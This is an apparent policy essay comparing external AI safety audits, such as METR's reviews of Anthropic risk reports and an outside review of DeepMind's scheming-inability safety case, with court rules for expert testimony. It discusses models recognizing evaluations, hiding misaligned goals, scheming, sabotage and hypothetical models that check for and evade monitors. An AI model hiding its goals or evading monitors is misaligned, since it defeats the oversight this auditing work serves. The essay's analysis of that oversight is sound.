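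By March 2026, problems with the tests had become more serious. In its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its alignment assessment. METR marked this claim "uncertain". Many of the assessment's scenarios were artificial, and METR expected that models could recognize them. Anthropic had not analysed in depth how recognizing them affected the model's behaviour. An older model, Opus 4.5, also did most of the grading in some of the scenarios designed to tempt Opus 4.6.

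METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do on its own. The main evidence was again a small staff survey. METR also wanted more falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete, because a wrong prediction would give clear warning that Anthropic had underestimated the model. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible".

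The March review also shows some objections that METR dropped or softened. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power, and METR at first considered the information about this scan a significant issue. METR lowered the issue to minor after Anthropic explained privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the training environments and that people had done a basic check of those. METR also objected when the new model refused to help with AI safety research much less often than earlier models had. It removed that objection after Anthropic explained the cause, but the public review doesn't include the explanation, so readers can't judge whether it should have satisfied METR.

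As in the pilot, METR reviewed a document that was still changing. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the versions it received on February 11 and March 3, with an appendix on the differences.

Apollo Research reportedly responded to the same problem differently, declining to draw a formal conclusion about Opus 4.6's alignment because the model so often recognized that it was in a test. This was reasonable if Apollo had only test behaviour to consider, whereas METR could also consider how the model had behaved in public use. But a refusal is easy to misread. A developer may report that an outside group found nothing alarming, and a critic that the group could not vouch for the model. An auditor who declines to conclude should therefore publish what it tested, how often the model showed awareness of being tested, and what further experiment would have allowed a conclusion.

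### The August 2026 report and the factor of two

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of mid-July, and METR reviewed two of the report's sections separately. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic argued that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also listed its own doubts, including that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

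At the start of METR's October 20 review of that section, Jurkovic and colleagues called the review "relatively lightweight" because they had used only Anthropic's internal report. They also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It did neither, and its comments led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusion. A few sentences like these keep readers from mistaking a careful reading of a document for an investigation of a company.

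METR had much more information for its November 5 review, on automated research. It received a private version of the report and extensive other data as part of a wider assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for that assessment. The important question was whether the models had crossed Anthropic's recently revised twofold threshold.

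Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the August report than in its public claim that the speed-up was not yet twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's figure of 1.97 also came from the private version.

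A speed-up of 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. METR's statement that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold was therefore close to what Anthropic had written in private. METR disagreed mainly with the certainty of the public version. Someone who read only the public report could easily think that METR had overruled a firm finding. Reviewers with access to both versions should state which one they disagree with.

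Anthropic then quickly changed its position. In early November, Cotra recounts, the company wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR's review, it announced that it had met it.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't quite settle whether METR was right, because METR was judging the models that existed in July and the announcement looked ahead to future models. Expected progress counts towards the threshold as well as observed progress, so Anthropic could have been right both in August and in November. "Plausible" is also such a weak word that almost no outcome would have proved METR wrong. If METR had given a probability that the July models were over the threshold, and said what later evidence would decide the question, the case could one day count towards a record of how reliable its judgments are.

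### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

METR worked from private material, but a team with almost no access to the developer can also find serious problems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines an argument that Google DeepMind published about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified the intent of its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

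DeepMind argued that Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. DeepMind tested Gemini on simpler tasks as proxies for these abilities and concluded from the results that it did not have enough of them.

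The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion. Reviewers go through the argument step by step and record "defeaters", or reasons a step might fail. Each team member first read the case alone and wrote down concerns, so that early opinions would not steer the group. Later, two members each took one branch of the argument and then criticized each other's work.

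The reviewers' most important objection was to how DeepMind inferred safety from the test results. DeepMind takes a low stealth score to show that a model is safe because it claims that a model needs top human-level stealth to do severe harm. If that claim is false, the scores can be correct and still not show that the model is safe. DeepMind described its support for part of the claim as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph arguing that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company.

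Barrett and colleagues offered two counterexamples, neither of which involved stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

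The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital lost less than $1 billion, the point at which the reviewers' definition of severe harm starts. The reviewers wrote that definition themselves because DeepMind had not given one. DeepMind could reply that both events were accidents, and that someone who wanted to cause one would have had to hide the intention. Still, if a single approved change can do this much damage, DeepMind needs better evidence that only an exceptionally stealthy model could cause severe harm.

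Other objections were about missing definitions. DeepMind's case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether "the model" included its tools and long-term memory, or whether the safety case had influenced the decision to release Gemini. Some of these may be gaps in the published paper rather than in DeepMind's thinking. METR could ask Anthropic such questions and remove the ones that had good answers, while Barrett and colleagues had to leave theirs open.

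Two members of the team also tried confirmation theory, a formal way of measuring how strongly evidence supports a claim. They found that it made them examine the evidence from new angles, but the outputs were "not directly useful". Auditors who try to express a disagreement in likelihood ratios may well find the same.

### Which elements recur

METR and the DeepMind reviewers all described their access. They also tied their objections to particular claims, so a developer can answer the objections one at a time. METR adds a separate verdict on the conclusion because it often accepts a conclusion while rejecting part of the argument. Barrett and colleagues presented their main finding as one about the scope of DeepMind's case and its usefulness for decisions, so readers cannot learn from it how dangerous Gemini is.

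METR has recorded withdrawn objections in different ways. In the pilot review, it gave little more than the totals before and after revision. In March it marked individual issues resolved in private correspondence, and in May it published two versions and reprinted the issues it had removed. The May method is the most informative because readers can see both the mistake and the expected correction.

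Reviewers much less often report anything that would let a reader judge the reviewers themselves. In the May review, METR doubted that Anthropic's staff were well calibrated. METR's conclusion relied partly on its own staff's general impressions of the model, but it didn't report how well calibrated they are. Reviewers may have little to report so far, because few of these judgments have had an outcome that would show whether they were right. Even when there is an outcome, words such as "plausible" and "very low" make the judgments hard to score.

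Anthropic addressed many of METR's objections before publishing the pilot report, and METR expected it to correct the survey result in the February report. This looks much better than the general record that the Belfer Center team found, though the two are not quite comparable. The Belfer Center team counted measures such as changes to a model, new safeguards and limits on access. Much of what Anthropic changed for METR was the text of a report, and an edit such as adding the word "modest" takes much less work than retraining a model.

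## What courts require of experts who rely on their own judgment

METR and the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case chose how much to tell readers about their methods, but expert witnesses have much less choice. For about a century, courts have been working out when an expert may give an opinion that the judge and jury can't check themselves, and they now apply two separate sets of rules.

Rules of admissibility determine whether the judge or jury may hear an expert's opinion. Rules of disclosure determine what the expert's side must hand over beforehand so that the other side can prepare a reply. An opinion can satisfy one set of rules and fail the other. For example, a chemist with an excellent method may be barred from testifying if the lawyers who hired her don't disclose her report until the morning of the trial. An astrologer can't testify about what caused a fire, even after disclosing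 every chart.

### From general acceptance to reliability

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let a man accused of murder call an expert on an early lie detector based on blood pressure. Courts read the case as requiring a scientific technique to be "generally accepted" in its field before an expert could rely on it. Judges therefore left most of the assessment of reliability to the expert's own profession. Such a rule would give an AI auditor little room to depart from standardized evaluations, because auditors have no accepted method for deciding, for example, how much to discount a score when the model recognized the test.

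Federal courts dropped the *Frye* rule after two families blamed the anti-nausea drug Bendectin for their children's birth defects. Published studies of pregnant women had found no link. The families' experts relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and their own unpublished reanalysis of the published data. That reanalysis is close to what an auditor does with a developer's risk report. The appeals court rejected the testimony under *Frye*. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced *Frye* and sent the case back. The families still lost, because the appeals court found the testimony unreliable under the new standard.

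According to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), trial judges must now decide for themselves whether an expert's principles are more likely than not reliable, and whether the expert applied them reliably to the case. Some states, including New York, still follow the *Frye* standard instead.

The Court suggested five factors that a judge may consider. Each has a rough equivalent for an AI auditor:

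| *Daubert* factor | Question for an AI auditor |
|---|---|
| Whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so | What finding would have shown that your reading of the evidence was wrong, and did you look for it? |
| Peer review and publication | Who outside your team and the developer has examined how you reached this judgment? |
| The known or potential rate of error | How often have judgments of this kind turned out right? |
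| Standards that control how people use the technique | What written procedure did you follow, and where did you leave it? |
| General acceptance in the field | Would other auditors weigh this evidence in the same way? |

Most auditors would struggle to answer the question about errors, as many forensic examiners have. General acceptance is easier to show but may be weak evidence of reliability. The Supreme Court later remarked that acceptance within a discipline doesn't help if the discipline itself is unreliable, and gave astrology as an example. Agreement among a few dozen AI auditors who trained at the same organizations would deserve some of the same caution.

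In *Daubert*, the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to look at methods rather than conclusions, but an expert can draw far too much from a respectable kind of evidence. Robert Joiner, an electrician in Georgia, often put his hands and arms into transformer fluid, some of which contained toxic chemicals called PCBs. He developed lung cancer, and his experts testified that PCBs had contributed. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the Court explained why the trial judge could exclude their testimony. The experts cited studies of infant mice that had received massive, concentrated doses by injection and developed a different cancer. They also cited four studies of people. In two, the researchers were unwilling to link PCBs to the extra cancer deaths they saw. Another didn't mention PCBs, and the fourth involved people who had also swallowed toxic rice oil.

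Joiner's lawyers defended the use of animal studies in general, but the Supreme Court said the issue was whether these particular studies supported the experts' opinions. ELR's *General Elec. Co. v. Joiner* quotes the Court's statement that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. The judge need not accept an expert's word alone that the data support the conclusion.

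AI auditors often have to cross a similar gap. Suppose an auditor sees a model sabotage a small coding exercise and concludes that it might sabotage its developer's training runs. The exercise may have involved an earlier version of the model, an artificial instruction, no human reviewer and much wider permissions than the model has in normal use. Simulated tests can be good evidence of danger, but the auditor still has to explain why each difference doesn't matter or how much it reduces the concern.

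Justice Stevens, who dissented in part, thought the majority was wrong to approve evaluating Joiner's studies one at a time. In his view, experienced scientists can legitimately reach a conclusion by weighing all the evidence together, even if no single study would be enough. METR did something like this when it combined test results, staff impressions and a lack of reported successes to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk. Stevens's point is a good one, but it makes it more important for auditors who rely on combined evidence to explain how the pieces support one another, since a reader who checks them one by one will find each one weak.

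### The tyre expert in *Kumho Tire*

Joiner's experts had studies to cite, but Dennis Carlson, a tyre-failure analyst, relied mostly on what he could see and feel. In July 1993, a rear tyre on Patrick Carmichael's minivan blew out, and one passenger died. The family sued the tyre's maker and distributor, and their case depended largely on Carlson, who had a master's degree in mechanical engineering and ten years' experience at Michelin. The U.S. Supreme Court examined his reasoning closely in *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999).

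The tread had separated from the body of the tyre, and the dispute was about why. Carlson reasoned by elimination. A tyre with too little air or too much weight on it bends too far and heats up, which can break the bond between tread and body. Engineers call this overdeflection. If it wasn't the cause, Carlson said, the cause was ordinarily a defect. He looked for four signs of overdeflection:

- more wear on the edge of the tread than in the centre
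- a groove where the tyre's inner wire loop had pressed too hard against the wheel
- discoloured or deteriorating sidewalls
- marks where the tyre met the rim of the wheel

Unless he found at least two of these signs, and had no reason to suspect a rarer cause, he blamed a defect.

This tyre was about five years old. Its tread had worn from 11/32 of an inch to 3/32 in some places and to nothing in others, and it had at least two badly repaired punctures. Carlson admitted the tyre showed all four signs to a limited degree, but he judged each insignificant. For example, the extra wear was mainly on one edge, whereas he would have expected overdeflection to wear both. He therefore counted fewer than two signs and concluded that the tyre was defective.

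The trial judge accepted Carlson's qualifications but found that none of the *Daubert* factors supported his method. When the family objected that this was too rigid, the judge looked for any other reason to trust the method, found none and excluded the testimony again. Without it, the family lost. An appeals court reversed the decision because it thought *Daubert* applied only to scientific testimony, while Carlson had relied on experience. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that distinction. It held that every expert's testimony must be reliable, whatever the source of the expertise, but that judges have wide latitude in how they check it.

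Eight of the nine justices also upheld the exclusion itself. They accepted that a qualified person can often recognize tyre abuse by sight and touch. They doubted that Carlson could make the fine distinctions on which his conclusion about this tyre depended, for several reasons:

- He claimed to understand what small differences in tread wear meant, but couldn't tell from the tread whether the tyre had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000.
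- When lawyers asked how he distinguished an overdeflected tyre from one that merely looked overdeflected, he repeatedly said that his analysis was subjective.
- He formed his first conclusions from photographs, and inspected the tyre for only a few hours on the morning of his first deposition.
- In an earlier signed report, he had ruled out overdeflection simply because the rim marks looked normal. He had not relied on the two-sign rule.
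- He said that he would ideally compare a suspicious groove with those on many similar tyres, but he had not examined many.
- The record contained no evidence that other experts used his rule, and nobody cited a paper that validated it.

An AI auditor could easily make the same mistakes. An auditor might treat a model as safe unless it shows at least two of four signs of hidden goals, find faint traces of all four, and decide that each is too faint to count. That conclusion might be right, but readers would want to know whether the auditor wrote down the rule before seeing the results, how many comparable models the auditor has examined, and whether anyone else draws the line between faint and serious signs in the same place.

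The Court said an expert must use "the same level of intellectual rigor" in court as experts in the field use in their normal work. Not every expert needs published studies to meet this standard. The Court gave the example of a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff. A judge might ask whether others in the trade would recognize the tester's preparation as acceptable. The standard mainly guards against experts who are less careful than usual when they have a case to win. The Court noted that nobody had argued Carlson would have relied on these grounds to tell Michelin that a similar tyre was defective if he still worked there.

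The corresponding question for an auditor is whether it would accept the same argument from the developer. For example, METR faulted Anthropic's staff survey, so it could have explained how it gathered its own staff's impressions of the model, including how many people it asked, what it asked them and how much they had used the model.

Berger's *The Supreme Court's Trilogy on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony* discusses the rigor standard together with general acceptance. Both standards share the weakness that they depend on what other experts do, so an expert in a careless field can meet both by being only as careful as is usual in that field.

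### Rule 702 and experience

The federal judiciary's rules committee wrote these decisions into Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence in 2000, and the latest changes took effect in December 2023. The rule, which the U.S. Code (2023) prints with its committee notes, covers anyone whose knowledge, skill, experience, training or education makes them an expert. The expert may give an opinion only if the side calling the expert "demonstrates to the court that it is more likely than not that":

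- (a) the expert's specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- (b) "the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data";
- (c) "the testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods"; and
- (d) the opinion "reflects a reliable application of the principles and methods" to the facts of the case.

An auditor could address courts' requirements by explaining what their judgment adds to the test results, whether they saw enough to judge, why anyone should trust their method in general, and whether they applied it properly to the model being audited.

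The 2023 amendment changed condition (d), which used to require that the expert had applied the method reliably and now requires that the opinion reflect a reliable application. An expert who works carefully but overstates the result can therefore fail. In its note to the amendment, the committee warns forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty when their method is subjective. Similarly, an auditor who carefully reads 200 transcripts and reports that a model "has no hidden goals" overstates the result, because reading transcripts can't support so strong a claim.

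The committee's note from 2000 is even more useful for auditors, because it covers experts who rely mainly on experience. They must explain how their experience leads to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis for the opinion, and how they applied it reliably to the facts. Judges should not simply take the expert's word. The note gives the example of a police officer who interprets code words in a drug deal. The officer's principle is that dealers often use code to hide what they are doing, and the method is to apply long experience of such conversations to the one in the case.

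An auditor who says only, "I have read a lot of agent transcripts, and this model worries me," would not satisfy the note. The auditor could explain how their experience leads to the worry by reporting that they have reviewed 30 models, that 12 of them repeatedly checked whether a monitor was running, and that 9 of those 12 later tried to get around a monitor. To show that the experience is sufficient, the auditor would also have to say how similar the earlier models were to this one and how many of the other 18 tried to get around a monitor. If 13 or 14 did, the checking would be almost useless as a warning sign, because about three-quarters of the models tried to get around a monitor whether or not they had checked for one. Finally, the auditor would describe how they chose this model's transcripts, which passages showed the checking, and what innocent explanations they considered.

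Some auditors will have only an impression instead of such counts. They can say so, and readers can then give the impression less weight. The explanation doesn't prove that the auditor is accurate, since a person can describe a poor method clearly, but it lets other people find the part they disagree with. The note's three explanations would be most useful for the part of a departure that the cited evidence doesn't explain.

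### How unevenly judges apply these tests

Three decades after *Daubert*, judges still disagree about the basics of applying it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) recalled that it amended Rule 702 in 2023 partly because many courts had treated the conditions for admitting an expert as questions of weight, which meant the judge let the jury hear the expert and decide whether the method was sound. According to a committee document reproduced by Open Casebook, courts had admitted experts who did not meet Rule 702's conditions (b) and (d) "in a fair number of cases."

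Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, collected more than 1,000 federal decisions from 2020 on expert evidence. LCJ's *Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2021) found that courts often differed over the standard of proof. Two judges assigned to the same case even described the standard differently. LCJ wanted the rule tightened, and its members are often defendants who benefit when a judge excludes an expert, so its reading of borderline decisions deserves some caution. But the committee reached a similar conclusion about the courts' mistakes.

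Outcomes have also depended on who objected to the expert. The law professor Michael Risinger reviewed decisions from the first years after *Daubert* and found that civil defendants usually won their challenges to plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants almost never won theirs against the prosecution's. This difference doesn't prove bias by itself, since the two groups of experts may have differed in quality, but later criticism of forensic science makes it hard to believe that prosecution experts were so much more reliable.

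The committee considered writing a rule specifically for forensic experts, and *Conference on Proposed Amendments* (2019) records that a subcommittee under Judge Schroeder took up the idea. The committee's reporter recalls in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that Eric Lander, who co-chaired a White House science council's project on forensic evidence, had asked for an official note with detailed reliability standards. When Lander learned that the committee could write notes only to accompany amendments, he asked whether it could "change a comma" to allow for a note. The committee could not do that, and the 2023 amendment applies to experts of every kind.

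Applying Rule 702 to AI audits would likely cause similar trouble. Words such as "sufficient" and "reliable" leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies them, and a regulator under pressure to approve a model could find almost any reassuring judgment sufficient. Published answers to specific questions would at least let others see when the regulator had been too lenient.

### When a machine supplies the evidence

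The committee also published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, covering machine evidence offered without an expert to explain it. Under that version, if a machine's output would count as expert testimony had it come from a person, the side using it would have to show that it met the four conditions in Rule 702.

Some commenters thought the rule premature, most thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and others disagreed about whether an expert should always have to explain the system. In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now. It preferred a new draft limited to artificial intelligence. Under that draft, the side offering the evidence would have to give its opponent reasonable notice and would ordinarily have to provide an expert, but could rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances.

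Proposed Rule 707 is not law and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put it more than three years away at the earliest. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed at all. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee met in Boston that month. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin has suggested treating an AI system's statements as hearsay instead, in an article abstracted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026).

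Rule 702 already requires an expert who relies on AI to justify doing so. Auditors increasingly use models to read transcripts and grade behaviour, and Gautam and colleagues found that scores can depend heavily on which model does the grading. An auditor should therefore say which parts of the work AI did and what evidence shows that it does them well.

The drafters also did not assume that a machine's output is more trustworthy than an expert's opinion. One danger they listed was using a system for a purpose its makers did not intend. A developer does this when it uses a benchmark built to rank models to show that one of them is safe. If auditors have to justify departing from such a score, the developer should also have to explain why it relied on it.

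### What experts must hand over before trial

American disclosure rules are more mechanical than the rules on admissibility, so they are easier to copy. Rule 26(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies mainly to experts whom a party has hired to testify. The expert must prepare and sign a written report with six elements:

| What the report must contain | Question for an AI auditor |
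|---|---|
| Every opinion the expert will give, with the basis and reasons for it | What exactly do you conclude, how confident are you, and why? |
| The facts or data the expert considered | What did you look at, including material that you set aside? |
| Exhibits that summarize or support the opinions | Which transcripts or results should a reader examine first? |
| Qualifications, including publications from the past 10 years | What have you done that prepares you to judge this risk in this model? |
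| Cases in which the expert testified during the past 4 years | Which systems have you audited before, and what did you conclude? |
| Payment for the study and testimony | Who paid you, and what access, computing credit or future work did you get? |

The word "considered" matters because an expert who had to list only the material that supported the opinion could leave out any evidence against it. METR partly met this standard when it described private evidence from Anthropic that had lowered its estimate of the risk but was not decisive.

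The list of past cases lets the other side find earlier testimony and look for contradictions, but it doesn't measure accuracy. A list of an auditor's past conclusions, with the probabilities attached, would let readers check each conclusion as evidence came in.

By default, the parties exchange these reports at least 90 days before trial. A party that fails to disclose something usually can't use it in court, unless it had a good reason for the failure or the failure did no harm. Whether or not auditors should face sanctions, the timing is worth copying. METR finished its review of Anthropic's February report after Claude Opus 4.6 was in public use, so its reasons came too late for that release, though they could improve the next safety case.

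Rule 26 also protects most draft reports and most communications between lawyers and their experts from disclosure. Before 2010, American lawyers could often demand an expert's drafts, so experts avoided written drafts and notes. Requiring auditors to publish every draft might well have the same effect. A list of the objections that changed, with the reasons, would give readers most of the benefit. METR's May 2026 review was more open than Rule 26 requires, because it reprinted objections that METR had dropped in the updated version.

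Disclosure requirements in criminal cases were much weaker until December 2022, when an amendment to Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure took effect. Previously, prosecutors only had to give a written summary of an expert's testimony, with no firm deadline. Now, if the defence asks, they must provide a complete statement of the opinions they will present, the bases and reasons for those opinions, the expert's qualifications, and lists of the expert's publications from the past ten years and testimony from the past four. The expert must normally approve and sign the disclosure, and the court must set a deadline early enough for the defence to respond. If the defence has asked for the prosecution's disclosure, it has similar duties for its own experts. Unlike Rule 26, Rule 16 does not require disclosure of the expert's payment.

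The signature is useful in AI audits because developers often summarize outside reviews in their own reports, and a short summary can turn "we agree, but for different reasons" into "reviewers agreed". The auditor should therefore also be able to say whether they have approved the developer's account of their findings.

### The English duties

English law puts more emphasis on whom the expert serves. In 1982 the ship *Ikarian Reefer* ran aground off West Africa and caught fire, and its insurers accused the owners of causing both deliberately. The trial judge, Mr Justice Cresswell, blamed the length of the trial partly on experts who had misunderstood their role, and in 1993 he listed their duties. The Court of Appeal later reversed his decision about the ship but approved the list.

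Cresswell held that an expert's evidence should be independent and uninfluenced by the pressures of litigation. An expert should state the facts and assumptions behind an opinion and should not ignore facts that count against it. Experts should also say when a question is outside their expertise, when they have too little data to give more than a provisional view, and when they have changed their minds. The other side should receive any calculations, photographs or measurements that the report refers to.

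In civil cases, under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any duty to whoever is paying them. An AI auditor should similarly be able to say who they owe their honest opinion to, and what they would do if the developer disliked it. The answers are less clear for an auditor whose access depends on the developer's goodwill.

Practice Direction 35, which supplements those rules, requires an expert to summarize any range of opinion and give reasons for their own position. This is the English requirement most relevant to departures. In 2026, Anthropic, METR and Cotra disagreed about whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, or at least about how confidently anyone could say. A reviewer following the practice direction would have set out the main positions and the evidence on which they differed, then explained the choice between them.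 Applied to auditors, the requirement would mean stating what other informed people would conclude from the evidence and why the auditor disagrees.

An expert must also state who carried out any test used in the report, that person's qualifications, and whether the expert supervised the work. Many AI audits mix the auditor's own tests with results from the developer, so readers need to know which are which.

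Part 19 of the Criminal Procedure Rules imposes similar duties in criminal cases and adds two more. The expert's report must include the information the court needs to decide whether the opinion is reliable enough to admit. The side calling the expert must disclose anything it knows that might undermine the opinion's reliability or the expert's credibility. For an auditor, the second duty raises the uncomfortable question of what a critic of the audit would most like to know about the auditor or their methods.

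The criminal courts' practice direction lists points for judges to consider when assessing the reliability of expert evidence. One is whether the expert followed established practice in the field and, if not, properly explained why, which is almost exactly the duty to explain a departure. The list grew out of a 2011 report by the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform. The commission thought English criminal courts were admitting expert evidence too readily and wanted a new statutory test. The government declined to pass it, but the courts adopted much of its substance through their own rules.

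Since October 2023, a statutory code from the Forensic Science Regulator has covered much of the forensic work done for criminal cases in England and Wales. Practitioners whose covered work doesn't comply with the code must declare this in their report and explain what they have done to reduce the resulting risk. A court can take the failure into account, but it doesn't automatically make the evidence inadmissible.

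This would suit AI audits well, because it allows experts to depart from the standard without letting them hide it. Suppose the agreed procedure called for ten runs of a test and the auditor stopped after three because the model was plainly cheating. The auditor would declare the missing runs, give the reason and describe any other check, such as reading all three transcripts in full. But if nearly every audit departs from a standard that nobody can meet, such declarations will become routine and readers will start to skip them.

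### What changes without a judge or an opponent

The court in *Daubert* was willing to let juries hear some shaky evidence because it expected cross-examination, contrary evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to expose the weaknesses. An AI audit usually has none of these safeguards. The developer may comment on a draft, but nobody questions the auditor under oath, and no judge decides whether the method is good enough.

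Excluding an opinion also has different consequences in court than in AI auditing. When the judge excluded Carlson, the Carmichaels lost because they had the burden of proof. Carlson may have been right about the tyre, since the Court decided only that the judge could reasonably find his method unreliable. If a regulator refused to hear an auditor's warning on similar grounds, it would have to rely on the test score or the developer's own opinion, which may be exactly what the warning was about. The admissibility rules therefore work better as a list of questions that auditors have to answer publicly, even when the answer is "we don't know". It would be a mistake to require auditors to satisfy the rules before anyone listens to them.

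The lack of a settled field is a harder problem. Under *Kumho Tire*, courts compare an expert with others who do the same work, but AI auditing has few established practices to compare against. However, parts of an audit belong to older fields. Survey researchers know how to write answer options, statisticians know what a sample of 16 can show, and security engineers know how to report a vulnerability. An auditor can meet those fields' standards where they apply and say which parts of the audit have no standard yet.

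AI audits have no judge or opposing lawyer to test an expert's claims. Readers have to do that work themselves, so auditors should be required to disclose more. Saks (2023) argues that the need to screen experts grows when their claims are hard to evaluate. He adds that the problem is worse than it looks when one side has most of the experts, because the lack of disagreement makes it seem that there is nothing to disagree about. AI auditing often fits this description. Sometimes only one outside team has seen the evidence, so nobody else can object.

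But disclosure helps only if somebody uses it. In a lawsuit, the opposing lawyers have the money and the motive to read every page. A developer has the same motive when an auditor's conclusion is alarming, and METR's exchanges with Anthropic suggest that developers do push back on objections. When an auditor is more reassuring than the tests, the developer has little reason to look for mistakes, so someone else has to be given that job.

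In English civil courts, when both sides share a single expert, each may send the expert written questions to clarify the report, normally once and within 28 days, and the answers become part of the report. A regulator could let a second auditor with access to the evidence question the first in the same way, and ask the second auditor to argue against the first one's conclusion.

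## What the NAS and PCAST reports found about forensic experts

The hardest question a second auditor could ask the first is how often judgments like this one turn out to be right. Forensic examiners had to face that question only after courts had accepted their opinions for decades. The 2009 NAS report and the 2016 PCAST report found that examiners in most fields had no good answer. The PCAST report also explained in detail how they could measure how often they were right.

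### The Academy's 2009 report

Congress commissioned the first review in 2005, and the National Academy of Sciences published it in 2009 as *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. Its committee was most concerned about methods that depend on an examiner's visual judgment. A chemist who identifies a drug relies mainly on instruments, while an examiner who compares two fingerprints, bullets, bite marks or hairs looks at both and decides whether they are similar enough to share a source. The committee found that no forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to consistently link evidence to a particular person or object with a high degree of certainty.

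The other methods may still be useful. An examiner with a microscope may reliably determine some characteristics of the person a hair came from without being able to identify that person. The committee wanted researchers to define the question a method was meant to answer, then measure how well people answered it on realistic cases. They would need to measure both the average performance of examiners and the performance of the individual examiner.

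The committee also criticized how examiners wrote up their work. Some laboratory reports did little more than describe a greenish-brown plant and identify it as marijuana. The committee wanted every report to give its methods and materials, procedures, results, conclusions and, where appropriate, the sources and size of the uncertainty. It also wanted standard meanings for phrases such as "match", "consistent with" and "cannot be excluded as the source of", because they strongly affect how a jury weighs the evidence.

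Some phrases that AI auditors use need the same treatment. An auditor could write "We found no evidence of dangerous goals" after a month of determined searching or after a single afternoon, and a reader can't tell which from the phrase alone.

The committee's main recommendation was that Congress create an independent federal agency for forensic science, which Congress never did. The committee wanted the agency outside the Department of Justice, whose law-enforcement mission could conflict with the needs of science.

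### PCAST's two kinds of validity

In 2015 President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) whether forensic science needed anything more. PCAST compiled more than 2,000 papers and published its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, in 2016.

PCAST called a method objective if its written steps are so exact that a machine, or a person using little or no judgment, could carry them out. In a subjective method, important steps depend on human judgment. One laboratory can use both on similar material. For DNA from a single person, the analyst follows precise rules. The laboratory work for a mixture from several people is much the same, but examiners used to interpret the result partly by judgment, an approach PCAST found unreliable. AI audits can also use both kinds of method. An auditor may use a script to check whether a model's code passes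 its tests, which is objective, and read the transcript to decide whether the model meant to deceive anyone, which is subjective.

PCAST considers a method foundationally valid if suitable studies have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that are good enough for its intended use. A method is repeatable if the same examiner gets the same result from the same samples, and reproducible if different examiners do. Measuring accuracy requires both the false positive rate, which is how often examiners declare a match between samples from different sources, and the sensitivity, which is how often they declare a match between samples from the same source. Neither number is enough alone, since an examiner who calls everything a match, for example, has perfect sensitivity.

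Validity as applied requires proof that the expert used the method reliably in this case. The expert must have shown in tests that they can use it reliably, and must have done so here. Other people can check how the expert used it in this case only if they can see the procedures, results and notes. The expert also must not claim more than the studies support. For example, if examiners using a method wrongly declare a match in 1 of 50 cases, none of them should imply that their own error rate is lower.

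An auditing team could have one kind of validity without the other. Even if researchers showed that experienced readers of transcripts usually recognize deception, a particular auditor might still be bad at it or might have skimmed the transcripts.

### Why PCAST insisted on black-box studies

Researchers can't validate a subjective method one step at a time, as they can an objective one, because some of the steps happen in the examiner's head. PCAST concluded that the only way to validate a subjective method is a black-box study, in which researchers give many examiners many problems with known answers and count the mistakes.

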